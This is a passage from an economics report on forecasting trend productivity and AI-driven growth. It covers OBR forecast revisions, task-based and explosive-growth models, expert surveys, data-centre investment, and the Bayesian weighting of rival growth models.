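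After the 2008 financial crisis, the OBR expected productivity growth to return to normal within a few years. In a news report archived by News Sniffer, from shortly before the OBR cut its forecast in 2017, its chairman, Robert Chote, explained that it had judged that whatever was holding productivity back would fade as the crisis receded. *Trend setters* (2025), by the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, traces the revisions that followed. The largest came in November 2017, when the OBR gave more weight to growth since the crisis and cut its forecast by 0.6 percentage points.

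The OBR's estimate was still too high. The OBR's *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025) reports that successive forecasts had proved too optimistic, and that over ten years it had lowered its medium-term assumption from about 2.2% a year to 1.25%. The Resolution Foundation points out that actual growth since the pandemic had been about 0.1% a year. City AM's *Productivity growth twitchy in wake-up call for OBR and Reeves* reports that in March 2025 the OBR found that output per hour in 2024 was 1.3% below its forecast from the previous autumn.

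The next cut came in November 2025. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) lowered average GDP growth over the forecast by 0.3 points, to 1.5% a year, because of weaker productivity growth. In the new forecast, trend productivity growth rises from 0.7% in 2026 to 1.0% in 2030 (Moore, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*).

The OBR has made no large changes since. In March 2026, its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) again forecast that productivity growth would rise to 1.0% and kept the November forecast for TFP. In October, the OBR's next *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) left medium-term TFP growth unchanged and called it a "highly uncertain judgement". Annual government borrowing could be £50 billion lower if productivity growth turned out 0.5 percentage points higher than forecast, or £40 billion higher if growth were 0.5 points lower.

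The OBR still assumes that growth will pick up from its recent rate. That may be reasonable, because British productivity figures are also subject to large revisions. IPPR's *Navigating in the fog* reports that, before the pandemic, statisticians typically revised annual productivity growth by about 0.6 percentage points within three years. A year that first looks stagnant could therefore turn out to have had moderate growth.

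The OBR faces the same choice over longer periods. In *Productivity growth long term*, it asks whether a fifty-year projection should rely mostly on the past decade or on the trends of the previous two and a half centuries. It chose an average of 1.8% a year. In Bayesian terms, the choice depends on how tight a prior to put on the historical average.

### Trends estimated with hindsight

Some tests of DSGE models have avoided this difficulty by giving the model a trend that nobody could have known at the time. In 2012, Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi examined the problem by comparing a DSGE model with Bayesian VARs on euro-area data. Gürkaynak and colleagues report that Giacomini and Rossi found the DSGE model's performance seems to deteriorate over time when the trend is estimated in real time, without later data.

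Removing the trend from the data before estimating a model can let later data influence the forecast. Many common methods calculate the trend in a given year from the years on both sides of it. Suppose growth is 3% for three years and then falls to 1% for three years. A centred three-year average for the third year is (3 + 3 + 1)/3, or about 2.3%. Growth in that year is above this estimated trend, so a model that expects growth to return to trend will predict a slowdown. The model will look accurate, but only because the trend estimate includes the next year's lower growth. An average of the first three years alone is 3%, which would give the model no reason to predict a slowdown.

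Giacomini and Rossi measured how well the models fitted past data, not how well they forecast, and their result may not apply to every DSGE model. The US Smets-Wouters model avoids this problem because it uses growth rates and estimates a constant trend. But its designers had already seen much of the later data when they chose its priors, as the second section explained, so a good record can still depend on knowing the trend in advance.

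### What a better combination could have fixed

Better combination could have reduced some of these errors. After the mid-2000s, an equal-weight pool of a model with 3% trend growth and a model with 1.5% would have forecast 2.25%. If the true trend was 1.5%, the pool's error would have been half that of the 3% model from the start. But if the trend had stayed at 3%, the pool's forecast would have been 0.75 percentage points too low.

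The OBR already had some of what it needed for a pool. In March 2025 its central forecast had trend productivity growth averaging 0.9% a year up to 2029. It also published an upside scenario of 1.2% and a downside scenario in which growth stayed at 0.3%, leaving productivity 3.2% below the central forecast in 2029. Giving each path a probability would have turned the three into a single forecast that others could score. Equal probabilities would have produced an average of 0.8%, close to the central forecast, but also a one-in-three chance of stagnation.

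However, reweighting models can't make forecasters recognise a new trend quickly. Edge and colleagues note that the standard deviation of yearly US productivity growth is about as large as the shifts in its trend. Suppose a forecaster knows that the trend is either 3% or 1.5%, and that yearly growth varies around it with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the trend has just fallen to 1.5%, each new yearly figure typically multiplies the odds of the lower trend by about 1.65. Starting from even odds, the forecaster needs about six years to become 95% sure that the trend is lower, or about ten years if they initially gave it a 10% probability.

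This forecaster has the unusual advantages of accurate data and only two possible trends, one of which is correct. In practice, a method that uses only yearly productivity figures is therefore unlikely to recognise a change much faster. This makes the five years that US forecasters took in the 1970s and 1990s look less like a failure of judgement. To recognise the change sooner, they would have needed other evidence, such as a reliable account of what was causing it.

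No model discussed so far contained such an account. Forecasters could use the DSGE models to work out the effects of a new trend once they had chosen a value for it, and the learning rule could detect a new trend after the change had happened. Neither could have predicted in 1994 that productivity was about to accelerate. Changing the weights on the models could not have produced that prediction, whereas in 2008 forecasters only had to include a model with a credit market in the pool.

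Models like Comin and Gertler's, in which recessions reduce spending on new technology, come closest to explaining the slowdown. They could have shown the OBR that a financial crisis might hold back productivity for years. But growth in those models eventually returns to its historical average, so they would also have supported the OBR's belief that the weakness would pass.

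## How are forecasts of AI-driven growth made?

Most forecasts of AI-driven growth start from a baseline trend and add an effect based on theory. They differ mainly in what the theory allows AI to do. Economists who add up cost savings task by task usually get less than one extra percentage point of growth a year. Models in which AI can replace workers throughout the economy can produce growth of 20% or 30% a year. In late 2026, US productivity was growing somewhat faster than before the pandemic, but economists could attribute little of the speedup to AI.

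### Extrapolating past growth

A forecaster can extend past growth without any theory of AI, but the result depends on how much history the forecast uses. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, compares the steady 2% trend in income per head with a much longer record of total world output. Growth in world output has sped up over the last 10,000 years, first exceeding 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Extending this acceleration would put growth at 30% a year within a few decades, and Davidson calls growth above that rate explosive.

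David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a curve in which growth rises as the economy gets larger. Such curves produce explosive growth because each doubling of output takes less time than the last. For example, if growth starts at 3% a year and doubles whenever output doubles, the first doubling of output takes about 17 years, the next about 8 and the one after that about 4, so output would become infinite after about 33 years. In Roodman's model, the median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

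World growth since 1960 has been slower than this curve implies, and so has growth in the leading economies since 1900. The ancient figures are also too uncertain to show whether growth rose smoothly or jumped once, around the industrial revolution. Davidson relies mostly on the steady 2% trend for near-term forecasts and gives the longer history more weight in longer-term ones.

### Adding up tasks

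The best-known cautious estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won the Nobel Prize in 2024. It uses a result called Hulten's theorem. For small changes, the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) equals the share of the economy affected, multiplied by the cost saving in that share. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, a collection of fourteen forecasts, lists Acemoglu's inputs:

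- AI could affect 20% of the tasks in the US economy.
- Firms could profitably automate 23% of those tasks within ten years.
- Automation saves 27% of the labour cost of a task.

The first two numbers imply that AI affects 4.6% of all tasks. Acemoglu's result also implies that labour makes up about 57% of the cost of these tasks, so the calculation is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%

Acemoglu estimates a gain of 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. He lowers the estimate to less than 0.53% because most evidence on savings comes from tasks that are easy to learn.

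Other economists have used the same approach with different inputs. The table shows a selection from Cunningham's collection.

| Estimate | Economy | Extra growth a year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | United States | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | United States | 0.15 |
| International Monetary Fund (2025) | Europe | 0.2 |
| European Central Bank (2025) | Euro area | 0.3 |
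| OECD (2024) | United States | 0.25–0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024), median | Not specified | 0.68 |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | United States | 1.5 |

The figures are not fully comparable, because Goldman Sachs forecasts labour productivity and most of the others forecast TFP, which usually rises more slowly. But even with Acemoglu's own formula, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got almost ten times his result, only because they read the research on each input differently. The OECD's model also includes links between industries. Cheaper inputs from one industry help others, but spending shifts towards industries that AI improves little, which lowers average growth.

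These estimates use theory only for the effect of AI, so the forecaster needs a separate baseline for everything else, usually the past trend. The inputs also describe what AI could do at about the time of the study. If better AI raised the share of exposed tasks that firms can profitably automate to 50%, and the saving on those tasks to 40%, Acemoglu's estimated gain would triple, but only to 2.3% over ten years. In the formula, higher output doesn't lead to more AI or more research, so growth returns to its old rate once firms have adopted the technology. In the Penn Wharton estimate, for example, AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, and the total gain in GDP is 1.5% by 2035 but only 3.7% by 2075.

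### When AI becomes a form of labour

Models that predict very fast growth drop the assumption that labour is scarce. A standard growth model combines technology (A), capital (K) and labour (L) to produce output (Y):

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, because the same workers have to operate twice as many machines. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Technology doesn't have to double too, because the whole economy can use a new idea at once. If technology also improves by 10%, output rises to 2.2 times its original level.

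Economists call an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because people invest part of what they produce. Davidson argues that labour used to be accumulable too, because more food allowed more people to survive, and more people had more ideas. From about 1880, families in developed countries had fewer children as they became richer. Higher output no longer produced more workers, and growth stopped accelerating. If AI systems could do any job, labour could become accumulable again. Higher output would lead to more AI workers, some of them would do research, and their ideas would raise output further.

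A simplified example shows how this changes the growth rate. Suppose AI can replace all human labour, so that output depends only on technology and on capital, which now includes AI. It takes $3 of capital to produce $1 of output a year, the economy invests 25% of its output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Growth is then

0.25/3 − 0.05 = 3.3% a year

If research doubles what each dollar of capital produces, growth rises to 11.7%, and another doubling raises it to 28%. In a model that depends on human workers, the same improvements would make the economy richer but would not permanently raise its growth rate.

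One objection is that ideas are getting harder to find. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for decades while income growth has stayed constant. The models include this problem through an equation for technological progress:

growth of A = θ × A^(−φ) × R^λ

R is research effort, and θ (theta) sets how productive research is. If φ (phi) is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder. λ (lambda, unrelated to the prior weight in a DSGE-VAR) determines how much extra effort helps. If research effort keeps growing at a constant rate, technology eventually grows at λ/φ times that rate. If λ/φ is one half, 4% annual growth in the number of researchers supports 2% annual growth in technology. If slower population growth cuts the 4% to 1%, technology growth falls to 0.5%. If the number of AI researchers grows by 30% a year, technology growth rises to 15%.

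The same theory can therefore predict stagnation or explosive growth, depending on whether AI can replace researchers. Davidson considers both plausible. He put the probability of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time for explosive growth this century at more than 30%, and the probability that it would then cause such growth at more than a third, which together give a probability of more than 10%. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023. They put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026).

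The historical evidence for the mechanism is suggestive but thin. Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from each other since about 10,000 BCE. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by initial population, as the theory predicts. But five regions is a small sample, and Davidson notes that some also started with better plants and animals for farming.

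### Bottlenecks and replies

The strongest objection to fast-growth models is that some essential tasks will be hard to automate. Suppose the economy consists of many equally important tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). AI performs some tasks in unlimited amounts, while people do the rest at their old productivity. The table shows the largest possible rise in output and the average annual growth if that rise took 20 years.

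| Tasks automated | Displaced workers stop working | Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times (3.5% a year) | 4 times (7% a year) |
| 90% | 10 times (12% a year) | 100 times (26% a year) |

Half-automation therefore produces a boom but not explosive growth, even with unlimited AI. Bottlenecks matter much less when automation is nearly complete, provided people can move to the work that remains. If automation stops at 90%, the boom ends once output approaches the limit. Davidson accepts that a few essential tasks could prevent explosive growth, including some that people would rather have a person do. He replies that firms might eventually automate those tasks or reorganise work to avoid them.

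Regulation and long construction times could slow growth even if the technology works. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives the example of medical AI, which must satisfy device regulators, insurers, licensing boards and liability law. Economists quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* point out that power plants, data centres and robotic factories take many years to build. Davidson counters that the incentive to remove such obstacles would be enormous, and that one country doing so would be enough. He also notes that China averaged 9.5% growth a year from 1979 to 2018, so explosive growth of 30% a year would be about three times as fast as a large economy has already grown. But China was catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere, so it is a weak precedent for growth at the frontier.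 Davidson put the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than half, but said he had spent very little time on the question.

### Models that start from computing trends

Some forecasts use measured trends in AI as inputs to an economic model. The most detailed is GATE, which the research institute Epoch AI describes in *GATE* (2025). It has three parts:

1. Spending on AI buys "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The starting cost comes from actual chips, such as an Nvidia H100 that costs about $30,000 and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Studies of past progress find that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months.
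2. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of tasks. The user chooses how much compute full automation requires and how gradually automation proceeds before that point.
3. AI, human workers and capital produce output, and the economy reinvests part of it in chips, research and other capital.

Cunningham reports that, with the model's default settings, world output is growing by 30% a year by 2035. Growth can exceed 20% even when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. The model includes some of the obstacles described above: tasks complement each other, and the cost of adding compute rises more than proportionally with the amount added at once. Potlogea and Ho, who helped develop the model, conclude that growth surges more easily than they had expected.

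GATE uses trends only as far as the cost of effective compute. It assumes the link from compute to automated tasks, and Epoch AI lists the compute needed for automation among the most uncertain inputs. The model also leaves out technological progress outside AI, so AI in the model cannot speed up research in fields such as medicine or energy. This may make the growth forecasts too low.

Another assumption probably raises the forecasts. In the model, a planner who cares about everyone's lifetime consumption decides how much to invest, whereas real companies compete and cannot capture all the benefits. The model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was about $25 trillion, roughly thirty times what the United States was spending on data centres and their equipment in late 2026. The forecast therefore describes what an economy could do if it invested far more than it does. Erdil, a lead author, said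 he did not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's 2024 model links automation to computing power, which had doubled about every six months in leading AI systems. AI can perform any task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. If AI can perform every task within 20 years, growth reaches about 18% a year. Wages eventually fall by about 85%, because machines are no longer scarce and compete with workers for every task. The trend in computing power sets the speed of AI progress in the model, but data on computing power cannot show how complex human work is.

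### Adding an AI effect to a baseline

Other forecasts combine trend and theory more simply. In 2023 Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek started from the Congressional Budget Office's forecast of 1.5% annual productivity growth. They then assumed that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work accounts for 60% of the economy, which adds 18% to productivity over ten years. Finally, they added one percentage point a year for faster innovation. Over 20 years, these figures imply

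1.015²⁰ × 1.18 × 1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.94

so output nearly doubles, compared with a rise of about 35% under the baseline. The calculation separates the trend, the task accounting and the effect on innovation. But the innovation effect is larger than the gain from the tasks themselves, and it is the number with the least evidence behind it.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, published a similar exercise in 2024 using a full economic model. It assumed, based on earlier studies, that AI adds 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years. Compounding alone would raise output by 16%. In the model, GDP ends up almost 30% higher because firms also invest more and industries supply each other with cheaper inputs. The model adds these effects to the assumed productivity gain but does not explain the size of that gain, just as DSGE models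 work out the consequences of trend growth without explaining it.

The table compares these four forecasts by what each takes from data, from theory and from assumption.

| Forecast | Past data | Theory | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 1.5% baseline growth | Gains in tasks add up to an 18% gain | Innovation adds 1 point a year | Output nearly doubles in 20 years |
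| BIS | Studies of AI's effect on productivity | Investment and links between industries | AI adds 1.5 points a year for a decade | GDP almost 30% above baseline |
| Korinek and Suh | Growth of computing power | Machines replace scarce labour | AI can do every task within 20 years | 18% growth |
| *GATE* | Cost of chips and progress in algorithms | Output pays for more AI and research | Compute needed to automate tasks | 30% growth by 2035 |

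In all four, the assumption in the fourth column largely determines the result, and past growth data provide little information about it.

### Why the forecasts are so far apart

In twelve of the fourteen forecasts in Cunningham's collection, AI adds between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. The other two, Korinek and Suh's 18% and GATE's 30%, are total growth rates, though Cunningham lists them as extra growth. The scenarios of Korinek, Jones and colleagues, described in the first section, cover much of the gap between these two groups within a single model, by varying only how much work AI takes over and how quickly.

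Forecasters may disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, a view that Karger and colleagues attribute to Cunningham. They tested it with a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The survey asked for forecasts of US growth, first taking everything into account and then under three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching the current cost and reliability of human work. Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%, compared with 47% for a moderate scenario, in which AI can do almost all five-day freelance software jobs, and 39% for a slow one.

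The table shows median forecasts of annual GDP growth, in percent. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

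The overall forecasts are above the typical government and private baselines of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Even if AI outperforms people at most tasks, though, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5%, with a range from 1% to 7%. Growth models with a similar premise give 18% or more. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes comes mostly from different views of the economic effects of very capable AI, and much less from different views of the speed of AI progress.

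These results partly answer Davidson's 2021 complaint that economists in an earlier survey, who expected growth to average 2.1% until 2100, had not been asked to consider advanced AI. When Karger and colleagues asked economists to consider it, the forecasts rose by only about one percentage point. The economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population, limited infrastructure and experience with earlier technologies.

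Their answers may still rely heavily on the trend, since respondents saw historical growth data alongside the questions. A median forecast also does not show which mechanism, if any, they had in mind. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but the final sample had only 121, including 69 economists. The survey is good evidence that many economists doubt the fast-growth mechanism, but weaker evidence that they are right.

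### What data centres have added to GDP

AI can raise GDP through spending on data centres before it makes anyone more productive. To estimate this effect, Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, first extended the 2015–2022 trend in spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre construction. By the third quarter of 2026, actual spending was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP. He then used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's semi-structural model, to estimate how the extra spending affected the rest of the economy.

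As a result, GDP was only about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra investment was imported, and imports do not count towards GDP. Higher interest rates also held back other investment, such as housing. Including the extra spending encouraged by the rise in AI-related share prices brought the total to 0.6%.

Furman had earlier given a very different impression when he calculated that US growth in early 2025 would have been almost zero without investment in data centres and information technology, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*. His calculation removes the investment from GDP but doesn't subtract the imports that came with it. It also doesn't allow for the other spending that lower interest rates would have encouraged without the investment. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026)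 also found that AI investment contributed less to growth in 2025 than the spending alone suggests.

Data-centre spending raises growth only while the spending is increasing. In Furman's simulation, if it levels off at 1.6% of GDP, GDP is about 0.45% higher at the end of 2028, so the boom would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth from now on. If the boom and the share-price gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year. The simulation excludes productivity gains from using AI, which are what matter for trend growth.

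### What productivity shows so far

The first official estimate of US productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 was an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). A month later, statisticians raised it to 4.9%, as Reuters reported in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026), and raised GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. Quarterly figures are volatile, however, and productivity grew by 2.4% over the year to that quarter.

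Labour productivity can also rise because workers have more equipment or because firms use what they have more intensively. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a San Francisco Fed measure that removes both effects. That measure grew by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board (2026), similarly finds that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI.

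They nevertheless expect large and lasting effects eventually. AI use is growing rapidly, but most firms use it little or not at all. AI also appears to be speeding up research already, which is the part of the feedback loop that task accounting omits. Their examples include AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and coding tools that speed up AI research.

In Feng Difan's July 2026 interview article *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), Furman put average productivity growth since the end of 2019 at 2.1% a year. He thought AI might account for about half a percentage point of the cumulative gain over that period. He said perhaps a tenth of firms had become much more productive with AI, while some had become less productive for now because they were paying people to experiment with it. He expected trend growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some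 people in Silicon Valley hope for.

The learning rule from the previous section gives a lower estimate. A forecaster who put trend growth at 1.5% at the end of 2019, then saw growth of 2.1% a year for six years, would have raised the estimate to about 1.8%. The latest figure of 2.4% would raise it to 1.9%.

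## Which parts of the central-bank method carry over to AI-driven growth?

Most of the tools carry over, but the usual way of weighting the models does not. Econometricians chose how much weight to give each model by scoring its past forecasts. A typical model of AI-driven growth predicts ordinary growth until AI can replace much of human labour, so its predictions match a constant trend over nearly all the data so far. Past GDP therefore cannot show how much weight to give it. Measures that change before GDP does, such as investment or the share of tasks AI can perform, can supply some of the missing evidence.

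### Conditions that made blending work

The table lists five conditions that helped the combinations in earlier sections and compares them with the conditions for forecasting growth under advanced AI.

| Condition | Central-bank forecasts | AI-driven growth |
|---|---|---|
| Many scored forecasts | 78 in the test of the friction model, 184 in Amisano and Geweke's | None from an economy in which AI does most of the work |
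| Short horizons | Usually one quarter to two years | Ten years or more |
| Shared variables | All the models forecast growth and inflation | Trend models have no variable for AI |
| A stable trend | Roughly true in most test periods | The point in dispute |
| Models that disagree about the past | Often, above all in crises | Hardly at all until AI replaces much labour |

A forecaster who starts recording ten-year forecasts now will score the first one in 2036. One-year forecasts can be scored sooner, but a model that does well at one horizon may do badly at another, so Del Negro and colleagues estimate separate weights for each horizon.

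Nor can the forecaster check in advance whether the trend is stable, which is what steady-state priors rely on.

The most important requirement for weighting models by their forecasting record is that their past forecasts differed. The model with financial frictions could gain weight during two episodes of financial turmoil, but there has been no comparable episode for AI.

### Why past growth cannot set the weights

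Suppose one model has constant trend growth of 2%. Another also predicts 2%, but only until AI can replace most human labour, after which growth is much faster. Until then, both give each year's growth the same probability density, so p₁(yₜ) = p₂(yₜ). The Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model predicted the data than the other, is then

[p₁(y₁) × p₁(y₂) × … × p₁(yₜ)] / [p₂(y₁) × p₂(y₂) × … × p₂(yₜ)] = 1

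Bayesian model averaging multiplies the starting odds by this number. A forecaster who initially gave the constant trend a 90% probability would still give it 90% after 150 years of data.

A pool does no better. If w is the weight on the first model, the pool's density is

w × p₁(yₜ) + (1 − w) × p₂(yₜ) = p₁(yₜ)

for every value of w. All weights earn the same log score, so the optimal pool has no best weight to find. In the dynamic pool, the weight stays at the level implied by the forecaster's prior, which is 50% if μ is zero, and any lead that a model gained earlier fades. Del Negro and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from their formulas.

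Published scenarios of AI-driven growth can follow the same GDP path before they diverge. Most of those in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) follow the historical growth trend of 2.07% a year until the end of 2025, and the one where growth later reaches 30% follows it until the end of 2026. Another scenario is based on the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to kill everyone with little economic warning. In that scenario, world GDP follows the same path as in a more benign one until 2030, so forecasters could not use GDP figures from before then to tell the two apart.

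Fitting the historical record is also a strength of some growth models. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) points out that models in which research drives growth fit both the long historical acceleration and its end in the twentieth century. But a constant trend fits the recent part of that record too, and the older data are poor.

In practice no two models fit the past equally well, so model averaging can count heavily against an AI growth model for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose the model scores 0.1 log points a year worse than a trend model because it handles recessions badly. After 70 years, model averaging gives odds of about 1,100 to 1 against it. A forecaster can avoid this problem by giving both models the same equations for short-run fluctuations, so that they differ only in what they imply about AI and trend growth.

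### How long GDP data would take

Once the models do forecast different growth rates, GDP becomes informative at a speed that depends on the gap. If d is the gap between the two forecasts, σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth around its trend, and one of the models is right, the log of the Bayes factor rises each year by an average of

d² / (2σ²)

A total of 3 corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1. The table shows how long it takes to reach that total if σ is 2 percentage points.

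| Rival forecasts of annual growth | Average rise in the log Bayes factor per year | Years to reach 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 2.5% | 0.03 | 96 |
| 2% and 3% | 0.13 | 24 |
| 2% and 3.5% | 0.28 | 11 |
| 2% and 5% | 1.13 | 2.7 |
| 2% and 10% | 8 | 0.4 |

A large acceleration in growth would be obvious almost immediately. But the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s even with rapid AI progress, and it would take about eleven years to distinguish that from 2%. The effect Acemoglu estimates, 0.07 extra percentage points a year, would take about 4,900 years to detect.

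These are averages, and even when the expected total reaches 3, there is an 11% chance that the data will favor the wrong model. The result also depends on the starting probability. Evidence of 20 to 1 raises a 50% probability to 95%, but a 5% probability only to 51%.

A difference in growth that is hard to detect can still have large effects. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* estimates that growth fell from 0.6% to 0.3% per quarter in the early 1970s. With the same noise, a forecaster would need about 17 years to detect a change of that size. Without the slowdown, output per head would have been around 45% higher by 2016.

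Less noisy data would help, because halving the noise cuts the time needed to detect a shift in growth to a quarter. *Tracking the Slowdown in Long-Run GDP growth* presents a dynamic factor model that can detect shifts in long-run growth "in a timely and reliable manner" with real-time data. This is more encouraging than the five-year delays described in the seventh section, but the model can still detect a shift only after it has begun.

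One year of fast productivity growth is weak evidence of a faster trend. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade. Brynjolfsson sees this as a sign that AI's benefits are starting to arrive. Suppose one model predicts growth of 1.4% and another 2.7%, and annual noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the two models are equally likely at the outset, a result of 2.7% raises the probability of the faster trend from 50% to just 59%, and it doesn't show whether AI was the cause.

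Fast learning also lowers the odds of models that are right about the size of a change but wrong about its date. Suppose a model predicts 5% growth from 2028, but growth stays at 2% until it rises to 5% in 2031. Those three years would cut the model's odds by a factor of about 29, just before growth reached the rate it predicted. The GATE model is an extreme case, because its default settings imply 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely.

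The remedy is to include uncertainty about when the acceleration will start in the forecast. If a model gives the acceleration a 10% chance of starting in any given year, its density for a year of ordinary growth is at least 90% of the trend model's, so each such year lowers its odds relative to the trend model by at most a tenth.

### Tools that do not depend on past scores

The DSGE-VAR and the priors for long-run growth worked best when data could override the theory. For AI-driven growth, this is a reason not to use a single narrow prior on trend growth around 2%. A forecaster could instead give a 90% probability to a trend of about 2% (with a standard deviation of 0.5 points) and 10% to a trend of about 10% (with a standard deviation of 5 points). If yearly growth varies around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, one year of 8% growth would raise the probability of the fast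 trend to 73% and the estimate of trend growth to 6.7%. With only the narrow prior, the same year would raise the estimate to 2.4%. A year of 6% growth, which could be a normal rebound from a recession, would raise the probability of the fast trend only to about 17%.

Other long-run restrictions need the same treatment. Many macroeconomic models assume that workers and owners of capital receive stable shares of income in the long run. If AI replaces labour, capital's share should rise towards 100%, so a prior that pulls it back to its old average partly assumes that AI will not matter. The corrections that a DSGE-VAR estimates from old data may also fail to apply to the new economy.

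The forecaster also has to choose the strength of these priors by judgement, because past data cannot be used to estimate it. This makes a written record more important than it is at a central bank. Forecasters of AI-driven growth could record the weight they put on each model, their reasons for it, and the evidence that would change it, much as the Bank of England records its judgements. Karger and colleagues' survey is a start, because economists gave a 14% probability to a precisely described scenario for 2030, so others can later score the forecast.

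Scenarios are much more useful when they come with probabilities. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) assumes a 50% chance of a further productivity boom in each of two years. If the two chances are independent, there is a 25% probability of no further boom, 50% of one and 25% of two. The 50% expresses maximum uncertainty and is not an estimate, but readers can see it and disagree with it. A scenario should also specify next year's investment or automation, because two scenarios with the same GDP path until 2030 may differ on those.

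Finally, weights should be able to change quickly. If growth jumped to 10%, an average year of data would raise the AI model's probability from 1% to about 97%. The starting weight therefore matters mainly for decisions people make before growth changes, such as how much to invest in power plants or how to plan pensions. For those decisions, the only new evidence comes from measures that change before GDP does.

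### Investment

Earlier measures can affect the weights only if the competing models forecast them and their forecasts differ. Del Negro and colleagues show this for credit spreads. If a policymaker forecasts spreads with a separate model, the data on spreads cancel out when she calculates the weights on the other two models. A constant-trend model contains no forecast of AI investment, so someone has to add one before the models can be compared on that measure.

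According to Wachter and Wachter, capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, with $755 billion forecast for 2026. That forecast equals 2.4% of US GDP, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for telecommunications investment in the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter assume that companies invest only what they expect to earn back, and calculate that AI would have to become productive enough to add a total of 5 to 58 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030 to justify the spending.

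These figures are hard to reconcile with the lowest forecasts. Acemoglu estimates a gain of about 0.7% after ten years, which would be worth roughly $220 billion a year in the US economy. That is less than a third of what the five companies plan to spend in 2026. The comparison is rough because the companies also earn money abroad, but either the estimate is too low or the companies expect too much.

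Actual investment is also evidence against GATE's forecast, one of the highest. The model's optimal investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 65 times what the five companies spent. When Potlogea and Ho added uncertainty for investors and a gap between private and social benefits, the optimal figure fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far too high. Judged strictly on this failure, GATE should get almost no weight, but the error may come from its idealised planner, and the part of the model that links automation to growth could still be right. Potlogea and Ho also suggest that the world may be investing too little.

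A deeper weakness of investment as a test is that it reflects what investors expect. If they are wrong, as many telecommunications investors were, high spending is not evidence of higher growth. Companies can also profit by taking business from each other, which would not raise GDP.

### Task automation

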